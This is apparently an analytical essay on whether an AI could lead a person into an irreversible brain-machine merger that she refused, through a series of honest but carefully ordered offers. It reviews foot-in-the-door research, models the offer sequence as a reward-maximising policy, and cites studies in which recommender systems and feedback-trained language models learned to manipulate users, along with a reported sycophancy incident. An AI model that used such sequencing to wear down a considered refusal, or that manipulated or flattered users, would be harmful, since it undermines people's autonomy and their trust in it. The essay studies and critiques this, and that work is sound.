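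These results, even if all correct, cover only one or a few extra steps, and the tenth step in a series may add much less than the second. An extra request also means more time with the requester, which could raise compliance by itself. To find out whether a gradual increase matters, researchers would have to give two groups the same number of requests before the target request, with the requests growing steadily for one group and staying small for the other.

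### Shocks in 15-volt steps

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s had far more steps. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every mistake, moving up one switch each time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the participant didn't know that. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

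Steven Gilbert argued in 1981 that the small increments helped to produce this obedience. A man who has just given a 195-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse to give a 210-volt one. If he refuses, he more or less admits that he should have stopped earlier. Dolinski cites Gilbert when he writes that new totalitarian regimes rarely demand extremely immoral acts at first, but raise their demands over time.

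Gilbert's argument is plausible, but Milgram never ran the same experiment with a group whose first order was to give 450 volts. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many of the 26 men who obeyed would have done so without the small steps.

Milgram also ran a version of his experiment in which participants chose the level of each shock themselves. The machine had the same 30 switches, but only 1 man in 40 went up to 450 volts. The small steps did little without somebody giving orders. An AI that makes offers a person can freely refuse is closer to this version than to the famous one, in which an experimenter told participants to continue.

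People also seem to stop at particular points. When Dominic Packer compared eight of Milgram's experiments in 2008, he found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the actor first demanded to be let out. This fits Gilbert's argument, because people refused when something new gave them a reason to, rather than when the voltage passed some limit. If surgeons can remove a memory implant but can't undo a merger, moving from the implant to the merger is a similar break in the series. A person is more likely to stop and think before the merger if she knows it can't be undone.

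### Getting used to each step

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. People who move next to a railway line eventually stop noticing the trains, and a woman who was frightened before her first operation may be calm before her fifth. Her reference point, the state she compares each new offer with, can also shift. After a year with an implant, having one may feel normal, and she may judge the next offer against her life with the implant rather than her life before it.

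Both processes take time and repetition, so an experiment with two requests gives them little chance to work. A made-up scale shows how the number of steps could matter. Suppose that the merger is 100 points away from a woman's ordinary life, and that she refuses any offer that would take her more than 15 points from what feels normal. She would refuse the merger as a single offer. Her answers to a series depend on the size of the steps and on how far her sense of what is normal catches up between offers:

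| How far her sense of normal catches up before the next offer | Ten steps of 10 points | Twenty steps of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Refuses the 2nd offer | Refuses the 4th offer |
| Halfway | Refuses the 3rd offer | Accepts all 20 |
| Completely | Accepts all 10 | Accepts all 20 |

If she adapts halfway after each step, steps of 10 points take her 10, then 15, then 17.5 points from what feels normal, and she refuses the third. With steps of 5 points, the distance never exceeds 10. In general, the distance levels off at the step size divided by the share of the distance she adapts to between steps, so smaller steps or longer waits can keep every offer below her limit.

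This assumes that she refused the merger because it was too big a change. If she refused because she doesn't want her thinking to run on hardware at all, getting used to an implant doesn't address that objection. If she reasoned consistently, she would refuse the last offer however small the step was.

Getting used to something isn't always a mistake. Therapists treat phobias this way, starting a person who is afraid of spiders with a photograph and working up to a live spider. The person knows what the last step is and has asked for help reaching it.

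The best evidence that gradual steps make a difference comes from research on cheating. In experiments that David Welsh and colleagues published in 2015, people could earn more money by cheating over several rounds. Those whose opportunities grew from one round to the next were more likely to cheat in the last round than people who suddenly faced a large opportunity. Unlike Milgram's work, these experiments compared people who reached the same last step gradually with people who reached it abruptly.

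Welsh and colleagues explained the difference by moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for doing something they would normally think wrong. Someone who has excused a small lie can use the same excuse for a slightly bigger one. This explanation probably doesn't apply to enhancements, since a woman who accepts treatment for poor sleep has nothing to excuse. Habituation might apply, if each step feels less alarming than it would have at the start.

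### Starting with the most intrusive question

In the popular story, a frog jumps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly until it boils, though real frogs get out. If people behaved like the frog in the story, they would reveal more in a survey whose questions gradually became more intrusive than in one that began with the most intrusive ones.

In experiments published in 2012, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein asked people questions about sensitive behaviour in different orders. People disclosed more when the questions became less intrusive than when they became more intrusive. The researchers proposed that people judge how intrusive a question is by comparing it with the ones before it, so a fairly personal question seems harmless after a very personal one but stands out after a milder one.

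This result is a problem for the idea that people don't notice gradual increases. Apparently they do notice, and the increases put them off. But the result fits the idea of a shifting reference point quite well. Every question after the first is milder than what the person has become used to in a falling series and worse in a rising one, so a falling order should draw more disclosure overall.

Overall disclosure doesn't show how people respond to the most intrusive question, though, and for the merger only the last answer matters. When the questions go from most to least intrusive, people face the most intrusive one unprepared. They might refuse to answer it and still disclose more in total, because the other questions then seem mild.

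Dolinski describes a 1991 experiment in which Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig asked people questions by telephone about sensitive subjects, such as their income or whether they watched pornography. Willingness to answer rose by at least 10 percentage points when the interviewers first asked personal but less invasive questions. This result need not contradict that of Acquisti and his colleagues, who compared rising and falling orders, because Hornik and Zaig compared asking a milder question first with asking the sensitive one directly. A rising series could easily do better than no preparation and worse than a falling series.

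The woman who refused the merger has in a sense heard the most intrusive question first. Help with sleep may look trivial beside the merger, so she might accept it more readily. But the offers after that get bigger again, and her memory of the merger gives her a fixed point to compare them with. Survey questions are also a loose comparison for surgery, since answering one takes a few seconds and doesn't change the body.

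### Offers for the person's own good

Because Burger's 1999 review left out requests that benefit the person asked, its average effect doesn't apply to enhancements. Their effect could be smaller, because an obvious benefit gives people an outside reason for saying yes, which should weaken self-perception. It could also be larger, because the norm of reciprocity may now help the requester. Someone whose sleep has improved may feel she owes the provider a fair hearing, or even a yes.

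Health researchers have tried the tactic on several kinds of behaviour that benefit the person asked. *From Brochures to Videos to Counseling* (Albarracín, Leeper and colleagues, 2007) mentions earlier work that used it to persuade people who had been drinking to take a taxi. In the paper's own study, 400 people at high risk of HIV came to a county health department in Florida for what they thought was a general health interview. During a break, they could read brochures about HIV prevention, then watch a ten-minute video, then have a counselling session. An observer who seemed to be there for other work noted what they did.

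| Earlier step | Next step | Accepted after taking the earlier step | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brochures | Video | 90% | 75% |
| Video | Counselling | 57% | 29% |
| Brochures | Counselling | 52% | 48% |

Albarracín and colleagues conclude that each step leads people on to the next. But they didn't randomize who read the brochures or watched the video, so screening could explain the whole pattern. People who worry about HIV, or who aren't in a hurry, would be more likely to accept every offer. The brochures also made almost no difference to who accepted counselling two steps later, but that would be expected even if both links were causal. If the brochures raised the share who watched the video by 15 percentage points, and the video raised acceptance of counselling by 28 points, the brochures would raise acceptance of counselling by only about 4 points.

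The study also compared three ways the video might have led people to counselling, by making it seem more useful, less threatening or more frightening. Only usefulness fitted the data, and it accounted for about a quarter of the link between the video and counselling. This suggests that people went on to counselling partly because the video had convinced them it was worth having, which is a much better reason than wanting to look consistent. However, the researchers asked about usefulness at the end of the visit, when some people had already had counselling, and this could have changed how they remembered their expectations.

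Mistri, Tomescu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Four Interventions Using Behavioral Economics Insights to Increase Demand*, tested the tactic on medical circumcision in South Africa. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by about 60%. Because it permanently changes a healthy body, it is a closer comparison for an enhancement than a lawn sign is. Users of a popular phone app could leave their contact details on a form to get a call from a counsellor. The standard form invited them to sign up for circumcision. The foot-in-the-door form asked them only to agree to talk to a counsellor.

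The app could show only one form at a time, so the researchers changed the form three times a week for 15 weeks, in a random sequence. 118,337 adults saw one of five forms. The other three told men that many others were signing up, offered to reserve an appointment for them, or asked them to choose between booking and asking questions. The last column below combines the sign-up and booking rates to estimate how many of every thousand viewers booked an appointment or got a referral to another clinic.

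| Form | Signed up | Booked or referred, of those who signed up | Booked or referred per 1,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 14.4% | 9.0 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 7.4% | 11.3% | 8.4 |
| Others are signing up | 5.8% | 14.5% | 8.4 |
| Reserved appointment | 5.6% | 16.6% | 9.3 |
| Choice of two paths | 5.0% | 17.2% | 8.6 |

The smaller request brought in more people, but a smaller share of them went on to book, and all five forms led to about the same number of bookings. The simplest explanation is that the wording changed how many undecided people left their details without changing how many wanted a circumcision. Only 48 men in the analysis had a recorded circumcision, too few to show whether any form led to more operations.

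The estimates in the last column are rough. A data error kept 2,498 of the 6,652 sign-ups from reaching the call centre, and it affected sign-ups from the standard form more often than the rest. The estimates assume that the missing people would have booked at the same rate as the others. The experiment is also an unusual test of the tactic, because only the description of the first step differed. Everybody who signed up left the same details and got the same kind of call. Still, it is the largest of these health studies and gives no sign that a small first request led more people to book.

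Smoking is another test, since quitting benefits the smoker. In *Tabacco deprivation*, Joule (1987) asked smokers to go without cigarettes for 18 hours and found that the low-ball worked better than foot-in-the-door. So commitment to a decision may matter even when the person benefits from it, although 18 hours without cigarettes probably feels more like a burden than a benefit.

Another approach begins with something the smoker wants. *A study protocol for a randomised controlled trial* describes a programme for smokers with chronic diseases, most of whom don't intend to quit but want better health. Counsellors use phone messages to help them choose a change that appeals to them and is easier than quitting, hoping this will make them more motivated to quit later. *A general health promotion approach to helping smokers with non-communicable diseases*, a pilot trial of the same approach, adds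 that agreeing to an easier change should make people more confident.

This is the closest medical parallel to the refused merger, because the counsellors know most of these people don't want the last step when they accept the first. But a person who quits smoking can start again the next day. Many smokers also wish they wanted to quit, whereas nothing in the merger case suggests that the woman wishes she wanted to merge.

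Some health offers combine a benefit with a favour. *Applying citizen science to engage families affected by ovarian cancer* describes a programme that first asks survivors to visit a website made for them, and later asks for contact details of close relatives who may need genetic counselling. A survivor who agrees to the second request is mainly helping her family, so the usual research on favours may explain her decision better than the research on smoking does.

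### What trying a treatment teaches

Answering a stranger's questions about soap teaches a woman almost nothing about whether she should let six men search her house. But someone who accepts a treatment for her sleep learns whether it works for her, how her body copes with it, and whether the provider described the risks accurately. If all of this goes well, she has better reasons to accept the next treatment. Her greater willingness may then be a sensible response to new information, even though the compliance rates would look the same as in a foot-in-the-door effect.

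Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying people whose first treatment went badly. If people accept the second treatment because of what they learned from the first, a bad result should make them less willing. If they accept it because they now see themselves as people who accept treatments, or because they want to be consistent, the result should matter much less. Researchers could also give another group accurate information about how the first treatment worked for similar people, so that this group learns some of the same things without having agreed to any treatment.

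What she learns may still not apply to the merger. Her sleep treatment is some evidence about other treatments with similar risks, but very little about what it would be like for much of her thinking to run on a machine. The implant is more informative because it shows how she tolerates hardware joined to her brain, but it was removable and only supported her memory. Its success gives her a good reason to reconsider the merger if she refused because she feared the operation, but hardly any if she refused because of what she would become.

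She can also use the results of the early treatments to judge whether to trust the AI's forecasts, although the strength of this evidence depends on which treatments the AI offered. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is a reliable adviser, whose forecasts come true 90% of the time, rather than an unreliable one, whose forecasts come true 60% of the time. After three correct forecasts, she should raise her estimate to about 77%. But if the AI began with treatments so predictable that even an unreliable adviser would be right 85% of the time, she should raise it only to about 54%. The forecasts were honest and correct in both cases, and she can't tell how far to raise her estimate unless she knows why the AI offered those treatments first.

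## When an AI chooses the order of the offers

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers fixed the requests in advance and gave everyone in a group the same ones. An AI could instead choose each person's next offer based on her answer to the last one, and decide how long to wait before making it. This could only work if people respond to a machine's requests much as they respond to a person's.

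### Chatbots, avatars and robots

For *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021) built a customer-service chatbot for online banking. Participants played customers and asked it whether their debit card would work in the United States. The chatbot then asked them to fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Some participants first got a smaller request, to rate the conversation with one to five stars. The researchers also made the chatbot more human-like for some participants by having it call itself Alex, ask how they were and respond to their answers.

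| | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only about the questionnaire | 63% agreed | 84% agreed |
| Asked for a star rating first | 77% agreed | 95% agreed |

The star rating was associated with a rise of 11 to 14 points, and the human-like manner with a rise of 18 to 21. The small request raised the share of people who agreed by about a sixth. Adam and colleagues write that it made people more than twice as likely to agree, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

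Screening could account for this rise, because the researchers dropped 22 people who declined to give a star rating, probably about a quarter of everyone asked for one. The tactic would have raised agreement overall only if at least a third of those 22 had agreed to the long questionnaire after refusing to click on a star, which seems unlikely. The experiment also recorded only whether people clicked "yes", and nobody had to fill in the chatbot's questionnaire.

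Experiments in virtual worlds come closer to ordinary behaviour, because the people in them are going about their own business. In 2009 Paul Eastwick and Wendi Gardner approached users of the virtual world There.com whose avatars were standing alone. The researchers said they were on a photo scavenger hunt and asked each user to teleport to a distant beach for a screenshot. Users agreed more often if the researchers had first asked to take a screenshot on the spot.

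*To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World* (2020) reports a similar experiment in another virtual world, Second Life. This time the requester's avatar was a man, a woman, a flower, a balloon or a cube.

| Requester's avatar | Agreed after a first screenshot | Agreed in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 71.2% (57 of 80) | 32.5% (26 of 80) |
| Flower, balloon or cube | 39.1% (47 of 120) | 35.8% (43 of 120) |

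Both studies left out people who refused the first screenshot request. In Second Life, 87 of the 287 users who got that request refused it. If they are counted as refusing the trip too, the agreement rate after a first request falls from 52% to 36%, barely above the control group's 34.5%.

But screening doesn't easily explain why the avatar's appearance mattered, since it should have raised the rate for flowers and cubes as well. If users refused every kind of avatar equally often, counting the refusals lowers the rate to about 50% for the human-like avatars, which is well above their control group, and to about 27% for the objects, which is below theirs. So the tactic may have worked for the human-like avatars and backfired for the objects.

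This differs from the chatbot experiment, where the effect of the star rating did not depend significantly on how much human contact people felt. But the two aren't closely comparable, because a researcher controlled every avatar in Second Life, including the cube, and the users may well have assumed so. In 2019, Grzegorz Pochwatko and two colleagues compared human and machine requesters more directly, in a game world built for the laboratory. Participants agreed more often to requests from a research assistant's avatar than from a computer-controlled character, and the researchers did not reproduce the usual foot-in-the-door effect.

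There is less evidence on robots. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, tested fifteen ways for a cleaning robot to get people to move out of its way. They report that a robot used foot-in-the-door successfully in earlier research, apparently a 2019 experiment by Seungcheol Lee and Yuhua Liang. They tested the tactic themselves only for a robot in the home, where it might be useful over a long acquaintance. Overall, friendly and neutral approaches did better than negative ones, and threats and commands provoked reactance and fear. But both experiments, with 61 and 93 participants, took place online, so they show how people reacted to an imagined conflict, not whether they would step aside for a real robot.

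*A Matter of Height* (2025) measured behaviour around a real robot, though with only one request. Participants had finished an experiment and were waiting for their credits when a robotic table rolled in with a tablet inviting them to answer 300 more questions. More complied when the table was 95 centimetres tall than when it was 132. The table's height has nothing to do with whether the questions are worth answering, so a machine's requests, like a person's, can succeed for reasons unrelated to their merits.

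### The next offer as a decision problem

Computer scientists would describe the ordering of offers as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the later ones. For the woman who refused the merger, it has these parts:

- The *state* is what she wants now, together with her history of offers and answers. The AI has to estimate what she wants from what she says and does.
- The *action* is the next offer and how long to wait before making it.
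- The *reward* is 1 if she accepts the endpoint, here the merger, and 0 if she never does.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Let V(s) be the chance that someone in state s eventually accepts the endpoint if the best policy picks every offer from then on. Let p(s, a) be the chance that she accepts offer a. For any offer short of the endpoint, the value of making it is

p(s, a) × V(state after a yes) + (1 − p(s, a)) × V(state after a no)

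and the best policy always picks the offer with the highest value.

Here is a made-up example. If the AI offers the merger now, there is a 10% chance that she accepts. If it offers help with her sleep first, there is a 90% chance that she accepts the help. The chance that she then accepts the merger is 16% if she took the sleep treatment and 6% if she didn't. Starting with sleep therefore gives a 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 6% = 15% chance that she accepts the merger, so the policy starts with sleep.

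The formula doesn't count how much the treatment helps her. Better sleep matters only if it changes her later answers, so a useless treatment that changed them in the same way would score just as highly. The formula also has no penalty for delay, so the policy would wait a year between offers if that even slightly raised the chance that she accepts the final one. Her earlier refusal is part of the history and helps predict what she will do, but under this reward it gives the AI no reason to leave out the merger.

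A different reward would produce a different policy. If the AI scored points for her health and lost points for offering something she had refused, it might still begin with her sleep, but it would have no reason to continue to the merger. Somebody has to choose between these rewards, because the choice can't be settled mathematically.

### The order effect

The order effect is the final offer's acceptance rate among people who receive a chosen series of offers, minus the rate among people who receive a single offer with the whole path described. If 33% of people accept the merger at the end of a series, and 24% accept it when they hear about every stage at the start, the order effect is 9 percentage points.

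To avoid screening error, both figures have to include everyone who began, not just those still accepting offers at the last step. People who get the single offer should also be able to take the early treatments without the merger. Otherwise, some might accept the merger just to get help with their sleep.

A positive order effect could come from habituation or the consistency motive, but also from what people learned from the earlier treatments, so it measures how much the arrangement matters but not whether it matters for good reasons. The effect can also be negative. Someone who has just accepted three treatments may feel she has had enough, while someone who hears the whole plan may find it attractive because she can see where it leads.

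### Small pushes, multiplied

Suppose a series has five steps and a person has to accept each one to reach the next. If 75% of people accept each step, 0.75⁵, or 24%, reach the end. If something about the arrangement raises each rate to 80%, 33% do. Hardly anyone could notice the 5-point increase at any one step, but it raises the number of people who reach the end by more than a third.

| Steps | 75% accept each | 80% accept each | 95% accept each | 97% accept each |
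|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 24% | 33% | 77% | 86% |
| 10 | 6% | 11% | 60% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 36% | 54% |

Long series lose most people unless nearly everyone accepts each step. With twenty steps, a push from 75% to 80% acceptance at each step almost quadruples the share who reach the end, but only to about 1%. A push from 95% to 97% adds 18 points to that share. An AI with this goal would therefore do best with offers that are very easy to accept, because even a tiny push at each step would then get many more people to the end.

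The table assumes that the push works equally well every time, which nobody has shown. People might notice the pattern after a few steps, or the first yes might produce the entire effect. The table also assumes that one refusal ends the series, but an AI could return later with a different offer.

### Knowing her and changing her

Acceptance can also rise along a series when nobody's willingness changes. If half of a group would accept any step with a chance of 90%, and the other half with a chance of 60%, then 75% accept the first step. The reluctant half drop out faster, so by the fifth step 85% of those who remain accept. In all, 33% of the original group reach the end, the same share as in the example where the arrangement pushed everyone from 75% to 80%. An observer who saw only the first and last figures couldn't tell whether the arrangement had influenced people or the series had screened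 out the reluctant ones.

An AI that keeps records also gets better at predicting what each person will do. In the sleep example, its estimate that the woman will accept the merger starts at 10%. If her answer about sleep only reveals what she is like, the estimate might rise to 10.6% after a yes and fall to 4.6% after a no. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these still average 10%, because learning about a person doesn't change what she will do on average. With the original figures of 16% and 6%, the average was 15%. Better prediction can't explain the extra 5 percentage points, so the sleep offer must have made her more likely to accept, whether by teaching her something or by making her feel committed.

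This test works only if the AI makes the same next offer whatever it learns. Otherwise it can use what it learns to raise acceptance without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose half of a group would accept a treatment only if they heard about it in the morning, and the other half only if they heard about it in the evening. If the AI picks the time at random, about half of them will accept, but if it has learned which time works for each person, they will all accept, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

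To separate these effects, researchers could give some people a series that the AI had chosen for someone else, with the same offers and gaps but not tailored to their own habits. Others would get the single full description, at a time and in words that the AI had chosen for them. The borrowed series should do much worse than the personal one if tailoring explains the result, but it should still do better than the single description if the steps themselves explain it.

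### How such a policy can arise by accident

A machine can learn to influence people without anyone intending it to. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, showed this for recommender systems, the software that picks videos or posts for each user. Suppose people who love angry political clips click more than people with varied tastes. A system trained to maximise clicks over months, unlike one judged only on the next click, is rewarded for turning people with varied tastes into lovers of angry clips, because they will click more later. In simulations, systems trained for long-term clicks learned to shift users' preferences. The researchers reduced this by predicting the shifts and penalising any that went beyond what would have happened naturally.

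A later paper by Carroll and others, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), asks what a system should aim for when it can change what people want. People's preferences may differ before and after the change, so "what the person wants" is no longer a single goal. The paper compares eight possible goals and finds that each can either reward influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be useful. Rewarding an AI for satisfaction afterwards instead of acceptance wouldn't solve the problem for the woman who refused the merger. If merging left her glad that she had merged, the AI would still have a reason to lead her to merge.

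In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues later trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. When so few users are affected, an average over all users could easily hide the manipulation. In one conversation, a model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

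A milder version soon occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had unintentionally made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

A policy for ordering offers could develop in much the same way. If a company rewards its system whenever someone accepts the most advanced treatment, training will favour the orders that end in more acceptances, even if the engineers have never heard of foot-in-the-door. They might not notice the pattern, since each offer they inspected would be accurate and most customers would be pleased with what they got. But the recommender and manipulation results come from simulated users, and flattering someone in a single conversation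 is much simpler than planning a series of offers over years.

### What studies of AI persuasion have measured

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) studied a problem close to that of ordering offers, but within one conversation. They gave a language model a list of 31 persuasive strategies, including foot-in-the-door. At each turn, the model read the conversation so far, chose a strategy and wrote the next message, aiming to get a commitment to donate to charity. It succeeded within ten turns 83% of the time, compared with 55% for the same model without the list. Among those who began as firm non-donors, the rates were 50% and 8%.

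Another language model played the non-donors in the last result, which would be alarming if they had been people. Nozue and colleagues first told the simulated donors to resist, but dropped this instruction because it made their replies biased and repetitive. Real people who have firmly decided not to give may be much harder to persuade. Human judges preferred the model's messages to those of a version with ten strategies in 72.5% of comparisons, but a message can seem persuasive to a judge without persuading its recipient. The experiment also doesn't show how much foot-in-the-door contributed. The model chose one message at a time, without calculating how each would affect later answers.

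*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reports an experiment in which 480 people in Japan had text conversations with an AI that argued for healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu began with doubts, and in two of these groups it said on the third turn that it agreed. People's attitudes shifted more when Yuu agreed and less when it stayed unconvinced. They shifted most when Yuu agreed after chatting with them about their habits beforehand.

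This is a small example of a sequence, since the researchers planned both the friendly chat and the moment of agreement to make the argument more persuasive. It also involved some pretence, because Yuu's change of mind was scripted. Sasaki and Inaba measured attitudes by questionnaire around a single session, so the results don't show whether anybody ate differently the next week.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made many factual claims but tended to be less accurate. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

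The weak effect of tailoring is some evidence against the idea that an AI gains great power by knowing a person well. It isn't decisive, because the models had only limited information about each participant, whereas an AI that had made someone offers for years would know how she had responded to each. The measured outcome was also an opinion about policy, which a person can change without giving anything up.

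Researchers have run longer studies, but on different questions. In a four-week trial in 2025 with nearly a thousand people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that heavier users of a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This is a correlation, since people chose how much to use it. The finding bears on how attached people become to a chatbot they talk to every day, but the researchers didn't test whether that attachment made anyone accept a later offer.

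### What is extrapolation

Personal agents that handle email, shopping and appointments already deal with millions of people over weeks and months. They could space out offers and remember the answers, which a caller with a list of phone numbers could hardly do. But none of these experiments let an AI choose the order and timing of real offers over months and compared the result with a single full description, and no one has done this with people who had already refused the endpoint. It is an extrapolation to say that an AI could find orders far better than a skilled salesman's, that its small pushes would add up over many steps, or that they would overcome a considered refusal.

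The possibility is worth taking seriously because an AI can try more arrangements than any salesman and never gets tired of waiting. But being able to predict a person's answer doesn't mean being able to change it. If a woman would refuse the merger whatever came before it, an AI that understood her perfectly would know that no order works. Better prediction helps only if some order would change her answer, and we don't know how often that is true of serious decisions about one's own body and mind.

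Finding the right order by trial and error would also be difficult. It takes about 390 people per series to distinguish reliably between a series that 24% of people complete and one that 33% complete. Five offers can come in 120 orders, so testing them all would take about 47,000 people, which is easy for a large company. Ten offers can come in more than 3.6 million orders, which would take about 1.4 billion people to test, even before varying the gaps between offers. If each series lasted several years, the results would also take years to arrive.

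A capable AI wouldn't need to test every order, because it could generalise from similar people and similar offers. It could also practise on simulated people, as the models in the manipulation experiments did. But it would then learn which orders work on the simulation, and nobody could check the simulation against real decisions, because there are no records of real people deciding whether to merge with a machine.

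## Whether a series of honest offers is manipulation

An AI can choose the order and timing of its offers and still tell the truth about each one. Whether this is manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most agree that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. But plenty of seemingly harmless influence, such as dressing smartly for an interview, is also neither.

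Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of whether they are wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a bomb manipulates her but seems justified. So whether an AI manipulated the woman who refused the merger may not settle whether it wronged her.

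### Five accounts of manipulation

One popular definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses a person's reason, is too narrow because it excludes guilt trips and nagging. Subliminal advertisements would fit it if they worked, but the enhancement series doesn't, because the woman hears each offer, thinks about it and answers. Massimo Renzo has a more plausible version, in which the manipulator turns a person's ability to reason against her. She still thinks about what to do, but he arranges things so that she does something she has no good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view, the AI manipulates the woman if it arranges the offers so that she accepts the merger for bad reasons.

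Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting levers in another person's mind. The levers are her beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting. A belief should be true, a desire should match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and an emotion should fit the situation. She should also pay attention to what is relevant. Manipulating her means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Philosophers call this the trickery account, although the trick need not involve a lie. On this account, the series is manipulation if the AI is trying to give the woman a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as the belief that she must want to merge because she accepted help with her sleep.

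Other philosophers think manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of coercion. In a 1986 example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient isn't convinced he needs a drug, but he takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. A few polite offers, spaced a year or more apart, put little pressure on anyone. The series would count as manipulation on this account only if refusing had become awkward or unpleasant by the time the merger came up.

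In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, a definition that covers both trickery and pressure. The mistake is a faulty belief or emotion in trickery, and in manipulative pressure it is giving in against one's own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Shlomo Cohen, who published a rival book in the same year, doubts that pressure always works this way. He also thinks nobody can define manipulation exactly. In his view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, including playing on a person's weaknesses, not being open, and having effects she doesn't want.

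Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On their account, the series is manipulation if the woman can't easily tell that the offers are connected or that their order affects her. The main objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious to the people they work on. This shows that manipulation need not be hidden, but hidden influence might still always be manipulation. Alan Strudler, for example, thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes what a person does "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

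Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators choose whatever method works, without caring whether it helps the other person see reasons for doing what they want. One of his examples is a politician who gives sound arguments for protecting the environment, but only because they win votes. The voters reason well and reach a true conclusion, yet he has manipulated them, because he would have used bad arguments if they had worked better.

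Klenk's account gives the strongest grounds for calling an AI manipulative if its only goal is acceptance of the merger. To such an AI, a treatment matters only for its effect on the woman's later answers, so the AI is indifferent to her reasons throughout, even when an offer happens to give her a good one. But the account also counts a lot of ordinary behaviour as manipulation. Someone who dresses smartly for an interview, for example, has usually chosen his suit for its effect too. Klenk accepts that much manipulation is harmless, so calling something manipulation in his sense is a less serious charge than it sounds.

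### What becomes of her reasons

On the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts, the verdict depends on why the earlier offers made the woman more willing to merge. Here are the main possibilities, with the reason she would have for saying yes:

| What made her more willing | Her reason for accepting the merger | Is she making a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A new self-image | She thinks she must be someone who wants this | Usually, because the small steps revealed little about her |
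| A wish to look consistent | Refusing now would look odd | Yes, if she still thinks refusing would be better |
| Reluctance to turn back | She has come this far | Yes, unless stopping would really cost her something |
| Habituation | The idea no longer frightens her | Only if her fear was justified |
| Experience of a benefit | Similar treatments have gone well | No, unless the results are a poor guide to the merger |

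The AI is tricking her if it starts with her sleep because people who accept easy treatments begin to see themselves as keen on enhancement. It is then trying to give her a belief for which she has little evidence. If it starts there because she sleeps badly, she may still draw the same mistaken conclusion by herself, but nobody has tricked her.

People dislike seeming fickle, so the wish to look consistent gives her a reason to agree, but a very weak one for having surgeons connect her brain to a machine. The AI can make it feel stronger by mentioning it at the right moment, for example by remarking that she has said yes every time so far. Noggle describes a similar trick in his 1996 paper. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack, knowing that Jill is easier to push around when she is anxious, reminds her that she may lose her job. The reminder is true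 but irrelevant to their decision.

Reluctance to turn back can be mistaken or sensible. The weeks she has already spent recovering from surgery are no reason to merge, but if the implant would let her recover from the merger more quickly, that is a reason. If the AI offered her the implant to make the merger easier, it has changed her situation rather than her thinking, and philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. The political scientist William Riker called such tactics "structuring the world so you can win". Claudia Mills would reserve the word "manipulation" for interfering with how someone thinks.

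A 1978 example by Joel Rudinow suggests that changing someone's situation can be enough to manipulate them. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty sees through him, but the hospital's rules force her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. He still seems to have manipulated her, even though she believes nothing false. The woman with the implant is in a better position because she remains free to refuse the merger, which has only become easier to accept.

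Habituation raises the problem of whose standards count. Getting used to an implant corrects her fear of the merger if that fear was exaggerated, and on the trickery account that isn't manipulation. But if the fear was a sensible response to something irreversible, habituation removes a useful warning. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own standards, so an AI that sincerely regarded all fear of merging as irrational would not be manipulating her by wearing the fear down, even if the AI was wrong. Werner (2024) objects in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that such an account can't ignore whether the influencer's standards are valid. This objection matters for AI because a company could train a system to be sincerely enthusiastic about enhancement, and the system's sincerity would then be no evidence that it was right.

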